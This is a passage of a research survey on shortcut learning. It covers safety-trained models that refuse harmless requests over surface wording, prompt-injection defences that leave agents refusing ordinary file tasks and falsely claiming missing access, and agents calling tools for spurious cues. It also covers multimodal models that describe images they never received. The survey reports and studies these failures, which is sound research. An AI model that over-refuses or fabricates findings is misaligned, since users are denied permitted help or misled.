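Neither team tested the other's method. If a hospital already knew that the gender word in the prompt was the problem, CTTA would be the more direct solution. It averages the answers to both versions of the prompt, so the result is the same whichever gender the prompt states, but it requires a second query. TGS is more useful when nobody knows which spurious feature the model relies on.

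### Imperfect edits, extra queries and open-ended answers

CTTA works as intended only if each edit changes the spurious feature and nothing else. This was easy for the maths problems, because the editor only had to replace a sentence. For the biographies, Claude Opus had to change every pronoun, name and title that revealed gender, and Claude Sonnet checked the results.

The occupation results may overstate how well this works on ordinary text. The only paralegal biographies in the test set were ones the editor could rewrite successfully. The source data also had too few male paralegals for the reversed test, so the researchers rewrote women's biographies as men's. To edit equally many attorneys' biographies, they chose mostly men's and rewrote most of those as women's. At least 456 of the 582 test biographies were therefore produced by the same editing process.

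Language models often make changes nobody asked for when they rewrite text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to measure how much a single attribute affects the score given by a reward model, which scores answers during a language model's training. They used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it almost always corrected typing errors, whatever it had been told to change. They therefore rewrote each text twice, for example from negative to positive and back to negative, and compared the two rewrites. Both have corrected typing, so its effect cancels out.

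A CTTA user could do the same by having the editor change a woman's biography to a man's and back, though nobody has tested this as a way to correct predictions. It would help only if the editor made the same unwanted changes in both directions.

A man's biography and a woman's may differ in more than names and pronouns, and even a good editor can't determine all of those differences from one text alone. Cotta and Maddison show that averaging over edits can therefore guarantee only that similar people get the same range of answers on average, not that two people who differ only in the spurious feature get the same answer.

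The number of queries grows with the number of features and values. The maths task needed three answers per problem, and two features with three values each would need nine. Cotta and Maddison's method normally uses three rounds, each with two rewrites and one answer, but they ran only one round with GPT-4 Turbo because of the cost. Weighting the answers equally requires only the answers themselves, but taking the weights from the model also requires the probability it assigns to the input text, which many commercial services don't provide.

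CTTA and TGS both need a fixed set of possible answers, because a user can't average two letters of advice the way they can average two probabilities. Cotta and Maddison suggest asking the model to choose among its open-ended answers, but all their real-world tests were classification tasks. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) sets a looser standard for free-form text. If only the demographic details of a request change, the model should behave similarly, even if the wording of its answer differs. Its method enforces this through training, so it doesn't help a user who can't retrain the model.

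## Shortcuts learned in safety training and by agents

Safety training can teach a model a shortcut. Developers typically fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Any wording that appears mostly in the harmful requests then predicts a refusal, even if it has nothing to do with the harm. Narrow safety data can therefore cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles harmful ones on the surface. Emergent misalignment can similarly result from narrow harmful data.

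Agents can learn such shortcuts too. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or a file manager. A shortcut can make it avoid a tool it needs or call one it doesn't need.

### Refusing a request because of its first word

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models, which take an image and text as input. More than 80% of the harmless requests in VLGuard began with "what", and only harmful requests began with "share".

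After refusal training on VLGuard, LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, refused 4.5% of new harmless requests. It refused 91.8% of the same requests when they were reworded to begin with "share". The original model refused 0.4% in both cases. Hiding the word "share" from the trained model made a refusal less likely, while blurring the images or adding noise made almost no difference, so the shortcut was in the text. This reliance on wording also weakens the model's protection against harmful requests.

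Even without rewording, the trained model refused 68.7% of harmless requests from SPA-VL, another safety dataset, while the original model refused 14.7%. A developer who tested only on VLGuard would have seen the 4.5% and missed the problem.

Text-only models can learn similar shortcuts from longer phrases. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a request for help with a fake customer testimonial. Refusal training also links the harmless parts of the request, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video", to refusing. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from training requests and keep the rest. A safety-trained Llama 3 model refused 71.4% of these harmless versions, but only 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped more of the original details.

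*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that over-refusal appears in the early stages of safety fine-tuning, so stopping the training early would probably not prevent it.

### Unlearning instead of refusing

Chen and colleagues propose replacing refusal training with machine unlearning, which is meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model while preserving everything else. They adapt two existing methods.

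The first, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activations for harmful material:

loss on harmful examples = ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

loss on harmless examples = ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

M(x) is the activations in a few early layers, M₀(x) is the original model's activations, v is a random direction and c is a chosen strength. Suppose there are only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. Training then pushes the activations for every harmful example towards (6, 8), whatever its topic, so the later layers have little information they can use to produce a relevant answer. The second loss keeps the activations for harmless examples near their original values.

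The second method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes harmful text less probable. If r is the new model's probability for that text divided by the original model's, the loss simplifies to:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

With β = 0.6, as in the experiments, the loss is about 2.3 when r is 1 and 0.2 when r is 0.01, so training pushes the model less as it forgets. Simpler methods lack this limit and can make a model unusable. In *SafeEraser* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a method that just kept increasing the error on harmful examples reduced the quality of harmless answers to 0 out of 100.

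Chen and colleagues expect unlearning to avoid the shortcut of linking "share" with refusing, because it needs no refusals as training targets. They also trained on ordinary harmless examples to keep the model stable.

| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harmless requests refused, starting with "share" | Accuracy on ordinary image questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
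| Original | 64.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 78.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.2% | 4.5% | 91.8% | 78.2% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 77.3% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 1.3% | 7.6% | 77.0% |

The largest improvement came with RMU, which cut refusals of requests starting with "share" from 91.8% to 7.6%. Protection was slightly weaker than with refusal training, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one percentage point.

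However, these figures count only refusals, and the RMU model refused just 4.8% of the harmful requests while giving irrelevant answers to 94.0%. If the word "share" also made it give irrelevant answers to harmless requests, the refusal rate would not include them. The 84.2 points may therefore overstate how much more useful the model became. NPO is less affected, since it refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusal rate also leaves out irrelevant answers.

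Chen and colleagues also didn't test a simpler alternative, which is refusal training on a version of VLGuard reworded so that the opening words no longer predict the answer. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain requires unlearning.

### Shortcuts that unlearning can leave behind

Unlearning removes the refusal label but still treats harmful and harmless examples differently. The opening word predicts which treatment an example gets, so RMU could lower its loss by scrambling the activations whenever a request starts with "share". The table suggests that RMU did this to some extent. Rewording the requests raised the RMU model's refusal rate from 1.3% to 7.6%, while the original model's rate didn't change.

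*SafeEraser* found a much stronger shortcut. Chen, Deng and colleagues applied four unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5, then paired questions from the harmful training examples with harmless images. The original model refused none of these pairs, but all four unlearned versions had a refusal rate of 100%. They had learned to react to the question and ignore the image. Three of the versions almost never refused harmful requests, so the refusal rate probably includes other kinds of failed answers.

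The researchers reduced the rate to about 30% by adding training examples that paired the same questions with harmless images and the original model's answers. These examples supply a group that was missing from the training data, like adding pictures of waterbirds on land. For the best of the four methods, protection and the quality of harmless answers stayed about the same.

Single words can have a similar effect in text-only models. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) finds that, after unlearning, models misbehave on harmless questions that contain a word from the removed material.

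Unlearning may also hide knowledge without removing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress the knowledge, which later training can bring back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this return to repetitive sentence structure in the material to be forgotten. Paraphrasing that material before unlearning made the knowledge less likely to return and helped the model stay useful. Varied wording may therefore matter as much for unlearning as for refusal training.

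It is doubtful whether the results in *Safety Mirage* carry over to newer models. Chen and colleagues tested only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023, a limitation they acknowledge. *Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later applied unlearning to VLGuard with standardised question wording and counted irrelevant answers as well as refusals. On LLaVA-1.5, RMU and NPO both raised the share of harmless requests that got a refusal or an irrelevant answer from 10.6% to 33.5%. They were also much less effective on harmful requests, blocking only about 46%. The two studies used different training procedures, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

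On the newer InternVL3-8B, unlearning with both images and text made the model fail on almost all harmless requests. Yao and colleagues used settings similar to those for LLaVA-1.5, so better tuning might help. Their own method replaces some images with written descriptions, choosing the images for which unlearning would put the most pressure on the image input. On LLaVA-1.5, it blocked 97.6% of harmful requests, but 30.5% of harmless ones got a refusal or an irrelevant answer. These are all small open-weight models, so the results are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 refuse requests because of their wording.

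### Adding harmless requests that look harmful

Xue and colleagues keep refusal training but change the harmless examples used with it. They take harmful requests from which GPT-4o has removed the harmful intent and pair each with a helpful answer. The same phrases then appear with both refusals and answers, so the model has to learn to refuse based on intent.

They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones, using a version of Llama 3 whose refusals someone had previously removed.

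| | Before safety training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

With general examples, the model refused almost every maths problem. Matched examples nearly eliminated those refusals, even with about 90 times fewer examples. The matched examples had to resemble the harmful requests closely. With looser rewrites, the model refused 60.3% of ordinary chat requests, about as many as with general examples.

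The matched examples weakened protection and still left many refusals. They also depend on GPT-4o removing all the harmful intent, because any that remains would teach the model to help with it. Xue and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their figures miss unhelpful answers worded in other ways.

### Agents that lose ordinary competence

Some safety training aims to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested whether this training damages an agent's ordinary work. Agents were given 97 tasks involving office files, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack, with at most ten steps per task. The tasks contained no real attacks, but the researchers added suspicious-sounding phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs.

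They compared undefended models with versions trained by three methods, called StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
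| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

StruQ and SecAlign often made agents fail at the first step, before they had read any tool output. In one case, the user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder. The SecAlign version of Llama 3 replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed the file tools. It gave similar refusals at every step until it ran out of attempts.

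The comparison in the paper's abstract mixes two models. Mistral defended with SecAlign ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, while the 13% given for undefended agents is for Llama 3. Undefended Mistral ran out of steps on 49.5% of tasks, so SecAlign doubled its rate. That is still a severe loss, since Mistral went from completing half of the tasks to completing only one task.

Li and Zhao argue that early failures lead to complete failure because the agent keeps repeating them. Their explanation fits SecAlign better than StruQ. The StruQ version of Llama 3 failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but still completed 80%, so it usually recovered. The completion figures may be too high. In every row, completed tasks and timeouts add up to 100%, so either no agent finished with a wrong answer or the completed tasks include wrong answers.

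Li and Zhao attribute all of these failures to shortcut learning, but a failed first step could also mean that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to use tools or format its output. They checked that StruQ's failures weren't just a formatting mismatch, but not whether the failed tasks would succeed if only the suspected cue changed.

A second experiment, on 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation containing words such as "ignore" or "override", gives better evidence of a shortcut. SecAlign made Llama 3 refuse 1 of the 30 on general topics and 14 of the 31 that also used security vocabulary. The model seems to have learned to refuse when such words appear together with security vocabulary. StruQ led to refusals of about 70% of the texts in each group. Li and Zhao chose texts that exposed false refusals, so the rates don't show how often a defended agent would refuse ordinary documentation.

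Meta SecAlign completed almost as many tasks as undefended Llama 3, so defence training doesn't always ruin an agent's ability to complete tasks. However, Meta built it from Llama 3.1, and the paper doesn't compare it with that model.

### Agents that call tools for the wrong reason

Agents also learn shortcuts from training unrelated to safety. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code helps. In each experiment they added an irrelevant cue, such as the tag "REFERENCE", to either all the factual questions or all the maths problems.

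They then gave the agent new maths problems with and without the cue, and measured:

effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

After training with a tag that looked like an entry in a web index, the agent searched on 0.9% of school maths problems without the tag and 40.1% with it. Its accuracy hardly changed (84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it), because it could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. A developer who checked only final answers would miss the shortcut, although the extra searches take time and money.

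The shortcut didn't always form. Code-related cues that the researchers added to the maths problems caused few unnecessary Python calls on factual questions. The researchers suggest that an agent links a cue to a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely improved on maths. The cue's meaning also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. Because the experiment used only two tools, other differences between search and Python could also explain the results.

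The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. For one cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, the effect on difficult maths problems was 21.7 points when the cue always went with search, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. This suggests developers may not need perfectly balanced data. But each condition was run only once, so the threshold could differ in another run.

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward:

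reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call

A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether the question required the tool. A correct maths answer with one unnecessary search now gets a reward of 0.5, while the same answer without the search gets 1. The old reward was 1 in both cases, so it did not discourage unnecessary searches.

The new reward cut the effect of every cue to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on maths mostly stayed the same or improved. The developer doesn't have to know what the cue is, because the judge assesses only whether the tool was necessary. However, the results cover only maths problems, where the agent never needs to search. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would score just as well, so the method still needs testing on factual questions.

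### Reducing the shortcut without losing protection or usefulness

A method can improve any one of these results by making another worse. For example, a model can avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request, or avoid all wrong refusals by answering every request. A developer therefore has to decide how many wrong refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and the rest ordinary chat. At the rates Xue and colleagues measured, the model trained with general examples would wrongly refuse about 566 ordinary requests and answer an average of 0.1 harmful ones. The model trained with matched examples would wrongly refuse about 209 and answer 0.8. Matched examples may therefore be the better choice for a homework assistant, but the worse one if a single harmful answer could help someone build a weapon.

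A new method should make the model respond to what a request asks for, so its training data need both harmless requests with suspicious wording and harmful requests with ordinary wording. Most of the fixes above supply only the first kind. The method should also keep the model's answers useful, since an irrelevant reply to a harmless request is as unhelpful as a refusal.

For agents, the training signal has to cover individual steps as well as the final result. It should penalise both pointless searches and failures to open a file when the task requires it. Yang and colleagues' reward penalises only pointless searches, so it would never penalise an agent like the SecAlign version of Llama 3, which refused to use its file tools.

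## Testing whether a mitigation method has worked

Most of the methods above became known through their results on a few shared benchmarks, such as Waterbirds and CelebA. A benchmark is a dataset and a way of scoring methods on it, usually worst-group accuracy. Anyone who chooses a method by its benchmark score assumes it will do equally well on other data, and the evidence for that assumption is weak.

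### Benchmarks that disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) studied 22 methods on eight established benchmarks, starting with results that the SubpopBench project published in 2023. The methods' rankings on Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly. Their rankings on Waterbirds tended to be the reverse of those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, animals and plants in settings such as grass or dim light. For example, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

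The methods' worst-group accuracies were similarly spread out on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. So the rankings didn't disagree merely because all the methods scored about the same, which can change their order by chance.

The best method can also change on a single benchmark. In Bell and colleagues' own results, LISA, which trains on blends of examples, performed best on Waterbirds, rather than DFR.

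### Three requirements and the statistic K

To explain the disagreement, they propose three requirements for a benchmark:

- ERM failure: ordinary training does clearly worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to fix.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agrees less with dissimilar ones.

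The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic called K, which estimates how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

K = log [P(worst group's true labels | reweighted model) / P(worst group's true labels | ERM model)]

Both models have the same architecture. K is high if reweighting the groups makes the model much better at predicting the labels in the worst group.

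K is 2.39 for CelebA and −0.01 for ImageNetBG, a set of photographs meant to test reliance on backgrounds. If these values are natural logarithms averaged over examples, as seems likely from their size, the reweighted CelebA model gives the true labels about 11 times the probability that the ordinary model does, for example 0.87 instead of 0.08. On ImageNetBG, the two models do about equally well.

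K accounts for whether a model can use the feature, as well as how often the feature and the label go together. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, no model could use the backgrounds, but a statistic that measured only how often they go with the labels would stay the same. K fell when the researchers added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added noise to the birds.

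They then measured how quickly each benchmark's agreement with the others fell as the difference in K grew. The last column below shows this, and higher is better. The two middle columns are standard deviations in percentage points.

| | K | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
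| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements and MultiNLI fails the third. The case against MultiNLI is weaker than it appears in the table because K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing values from an image network with values from a language model. Only one of the other benchmarks uses text, so most of MultiNLI's comparisons were with values from image networks.

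A low K doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. The version of ImageNetBG in this study has no background labels, so reweighting could balance only the classes and could not reveal a background shortcut. K would also be close to zero if the network memorised the exceptions, because reweighting then changes very little. Using Group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values of K (a correlation of 0.97), but Group DRO also fails when the network memorises the exceptions.

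### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use whichever method performed best on that benchmark. They tested this on eight datasets by treating each in turn as the new problem. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this approach with that of two simpler rules. One rule uses the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. The other uses the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling.

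| New dataset | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | **87.4%** |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 71.8% | **74.2%** | 74.0% |
| Citybirds (birds on urban or rural scenes) | **89.5%** | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | **71.1%** |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | **80.0%** | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | **35.6%** | **35.6%** |
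| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | **86.7%** |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 58.7% | 58.8% | **59.3%** |
| Mean | 71.5% | **72.3%** | 71.8% |

Following the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting one tie. But its wins were small and it lost by almost eight points on MetaShift, so a developer who always used resampling would have done slightly better on average. The closest valid benchmark to MetaShift was not very close, with a K of 0.80 compared with MetaShift's 0.18. The advice is probably worth following only when a very similar benchmark exists. It can't be followed for text with this collection, which contains only two text benchmarks, one of them MultiNLI itself.

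Knowing which methods rarely do badly may be more useful. Resampling, reweighting, Group DRO and CRT had high worst-group accuracy on most benchmarks.

### A regional gap that was mostly not a shortcut

Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world, and image models often do worse on those from non-Western regions. Bell and colleagues found a low K for Dollar Street, which suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason for the difficulty, though a developer might treat it as a shortcut problem with region as the spurious feature. The three choices of method in the table differed by only 0.6 points, which is consistent with Bell and colleagues' finding.

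They therefore ask whether someone who wants to reduce the Western bias of image models should be developing methods for mitigating shortcuts at all. K doesn't identify the real cause. If a model was trained on few pictures of the stoves used in some region, for example, it needs more of those pictures, and reweighting the existing ones may not help much.

### What later comparisons found

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026) compared a dozen methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Most of the methods did not clearly beat an ordinary model with carefully tuned settings. The optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights all affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups. Randomly altering the training images in several ways was the most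 reliable improvement.

Six of the seven datasets concern gaps between people of different sex, race, age or skin type. Tan and colleagues say that such gaps usually have several causes, so their result is weaker evidence about shortcuts in particular. Altering images can also make a model rely more on a shortcut, as it seemed to do with watermarks in ImageNet.

Their way of choosing models is useful beyond fairness. They first pick the ordinary model that comes closest to the best accuracy seen for each group, then prefer a corrected model that beats it on every group. Suppose the ordinary model scores 92% on younger patients and 84% on older ones. One corrected model scores 93% on younger patients and 87% on older ones, and another scores 88% and 87%. Their method prefers the first, since only that one beats the ordinary model on both groups. Both corrected models have a worst-group accuracy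 of 87%, so that measure can't be used to choose between them. A rule that looked only at the gap between groups would choose the second, which is less accurate than the first for younger patients and no more accurate for older ones.

Researchers still mostly test new methods on the old benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes MultiNLI among its tests, and *SAGE* (September 2026) uses Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds may be too simple to reflect real fairness problems.

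### How many examples a group needs

A benchmark with the right kind of shortcut can still mislead if its small groups are too small. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

examples from that group. For an accuracy of 90% and a margin of five points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140. A margin of two points takes about 860. If the group makes up 1% of the data, as waterbirds on land do in the example of the thousand birds, a tester who collects images at random needs about 14,000 to get 140 from that group.

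If a group has only two validation examples, a model with a true accuracy of 50% on that group has a 25% chance of scoring 100%. If a developer tries 20 versions of a correction and each has a true accuracy of 50%, about five will score 100%, and the developer can't tell them from a version that works by looking at the validation results. This is why Delzer and Bender found it so hard to choose settings on their small datasets.

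Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate how well a model does on its worst group, because it is the lowest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups. With 20 test examples per group, its worst-group accuracy will be about 83% on average, and with 140 it will be about 87%. More groups lower the score further, so two papers that divide the same data into different numbers of groups can report different worst-group accuracies for the same model.

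Developers who have no group labels for validation lose more worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains an ordinary model, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, so it needs no group labels for training. *SAGE* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% when group labels are available for validation and 40.6% when they are not. Average accuracy is 88.0% in both cases, so it does not show the difference.

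### Answers about images that were never there

The tests described so far assume that a model at least needs the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) showed that this can be false for models that take both images and text. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas and gave them to models without the images. The study covered 12 models, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025 and since replaced by newer versions. On average, the models tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions of the kind that testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

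On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The wording of a question can reveal its answer, and some benchmark questions are probably in the training data. For a test of vision, these clues are spurious features, and a model that uses them can get a high score without using the image.

The share of accuracy that remains is hard to interpret because it includes lucky guesses. If a model is 70% accurate on yes-or-no questions, random guessing would still score about 50%, or 71% of the model's accuracy. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with up to five options, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and about 44% without them. It kept 71% of its accuracy, but only about 57% of its advantage over random guessing. The share also varies between models. By the paper's own counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept slightly less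 than half of its accuracy on MicroVQA and on one other medical benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They fine-tuned a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no access to the X-rays, its whole score came from patterns in the questions and answer options. A hospital that chose a system by its score on this benchmark could therefore buy one that can't read X-rays.

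The model's score also depends on how the tester removes the image. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Many benchmark designers use the first approach to find questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning existing benchmarks that deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking in two. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions.

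B-Clean also deletes good questions. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a perfect benchmark. The remaining questions are those where the text led every model to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 did worse than chance. The cleaned score therefore understates how well a model sees. Asadi and colleagues recommend using it only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

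Text-only medical tests have a similar weakness. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes an audit of 16 language models on MedQA, a widely used set of medical questions on which the best models score near the maximum. The researchers altered questions that a model had answered correctly to test whether its answers came from medical reasoning or from matching a familiar pattern.

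An audit like this needs a control because some of the original answers were lucky. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses the other 40 among five options. It gets 68 right, eight of them by luck. If it guesses again on reworded versions of those eight, it will get about six wrong, a fall of 9% that isn't caused by shortcuts. A fairer estimate would subtract the fall measured on questions reworded in ways that shouldn't matter.

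### A test procedure

Suppose a team has corrected a skin-cancer model that relied on rulers, which doctors had placed beside suspicious moles. The team could test the correction in this order:

1. Train a good ordinary model for comparison. It should have the same data, the same pretrained weights and as many attempts at finding good settings as the corrected model had. Otherwise the correction may win only because the team worked harder on it.
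2. Compare the two models on each group, using photographs that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. Give the number of photographs next to each accuracy. Because both models see the same photographs, the team can also count those on which only one of them is right. If the corrected model alone is right on 14 cancers without a ruler and the ordinary model alone is right on 4, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.
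3. Edit the photographs. Add a ruler to some, remove it from others, and count how often each model changes its answer. Make a control edit of the same size, such as a plain grey strip, because any edit can disturb a model. Then cover the mole and leave the rest. A model that still predicts cancer better than chance is using something else in the picture. If the model also reads text, send some questions with no image and don't mention that it is missing.
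4. Test both models at a clinic that supplied no training data, without adjusting either one. If both lose ten points there, the correction did not cause the loss. The best choice is a clinic where doctors use rulers for every mole or for none. A clinic with the same habit as the original one would hide the shortcut, just as chest tubes could hide one at almost any hospital.
5. Check for other shortcuts. Measure accuracy separately for each type of camera, for photographs with and without hair or ink marks, and for combinations of these, before and after the correction. Removing one shortcut can increase the errors caused by another, as it did with the cars in unusual places.
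6. Monitor the model in use. Record how often rulers appear, which cameras the clinic uses and how often the model predicts cancer, since a change in any of these can be an early warning. Compare a sample of its answers with later biopsy results, and decide in advance how many errors would be enough to withdraw it.

The first five steps can rule out a bad correction, but they can't show that patients will benefit. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* argues that benchmarks should only help developers find promising models, not justify using them. It points out that many health AI systems with high accuracy on stored data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients.

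Monitoring has the same difficulty with small groups as testing does. If a clinic sees 200 patients a week and 1% of them have a cancer that was photographed without a ruler, it will take 70 weeks to collect 140 such cases, and longer if the clinic checks only a random sample of the model's answers. The clinic can shorten the wait by following up every case photographed without a ruler, including those the model classified as harmless, and by pooling its results with those of other clinics that use the same model.

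## Research directions for new methods and the supervision they need

Like the clinic that waits 70 weeks for 140 cases, most developers have too few examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. Many researchers therefore want methods that need fewer of these examples, or that don't need anyone to label them. How much these requirements can be reduced depends on what can be learned from a dataset alone.

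### What researchers ask for

Surveys by Ye and colleagues and by Maheronnaghsh and Alvanagh (*Robustness to Spurious Correlation*, 2024) call for less reliance on group labels. Ye and colleagues point out that methods meant to avoid group labels usually still need some, either to choose settings or to train a model that predicts the rest. For many features, such as the stripes and medical devices in chest X-rays, nobody has recorded group labels.

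Maheronnaghsh and Alvanagh also want researchers to change the learning algorithm itself, because fixes built for one task may not work on others. Similarly, the *Call for Papers* for the SCSL Workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 asks how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, contributes to shortcuts.

A third request is for datasets that let researchers control the type and strength of the spurious features. Maheronnaghsh and Alvanagh wrote in 2024 that no such dataset existed, but this was already partly out of date. Ye and colleagues list Spawrious, a set of 152,064 dog pictures. Its makers presented it at the same workshop as a benchmark for "fine control" of spurious correlations, according to the programme by Asadollahzadeh, Ghaznavi and colleagues, *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning*. The shortage is worse for text, which accounts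 for only three of the 21 datasets that Ye and colleagues list, compared with 17 for images.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls for work on more complex shortcuts and on tasks other than image classification. Maheronnaghsh and Alvanagh want more research on language, and the workshop's organisers want more on reinforcement learning and large pretrained models. Some of this work has begun, since the workshop accepted papers on video and the later training stages of language models.

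Ye and colleagues also doubt that the usual goal of removing every spurious correlation is a good strategy, because many methods that raise worst-group accuracy lower average accuracy, and because an image's background can be useful context.

### Just Train Twice

The most common proposal, working without group labels, has a long history. In 2021, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced an early example, Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to the examples that a first, briefly trained model got wrong.

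Among the thousand birds, a first model that used only the background would get exactly the 20 exceptions wrong. If each exception had a weight of 49, the 20 together would count as much as the other 980 images, so the background would no longer predict the label.

Deciding when to stop training the first model is difficult. With too much training, it memorises the exceptions and makes no mistakes, and with too little, its mistakes include many ordinary birds. Developers usually choose the stopping point and the weight by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels.

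*SAGE* showed how much worse JTT can do on CelebA without group labels. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) tried a substitute that needs only class labels, worst-class accuracy. Using it, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 52.3%, against 81.1% with group labels. On Waterbirds the drop was much smaller, from 86.7% to 84.2%.

The make-up of the validation sets probably explains the difference. Half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so a model that misclassifies those gets a low score for the whole class. In CelebA, only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in the validation set are men. A model could misclassify all of those men and still have 94% accuracy on blond people.

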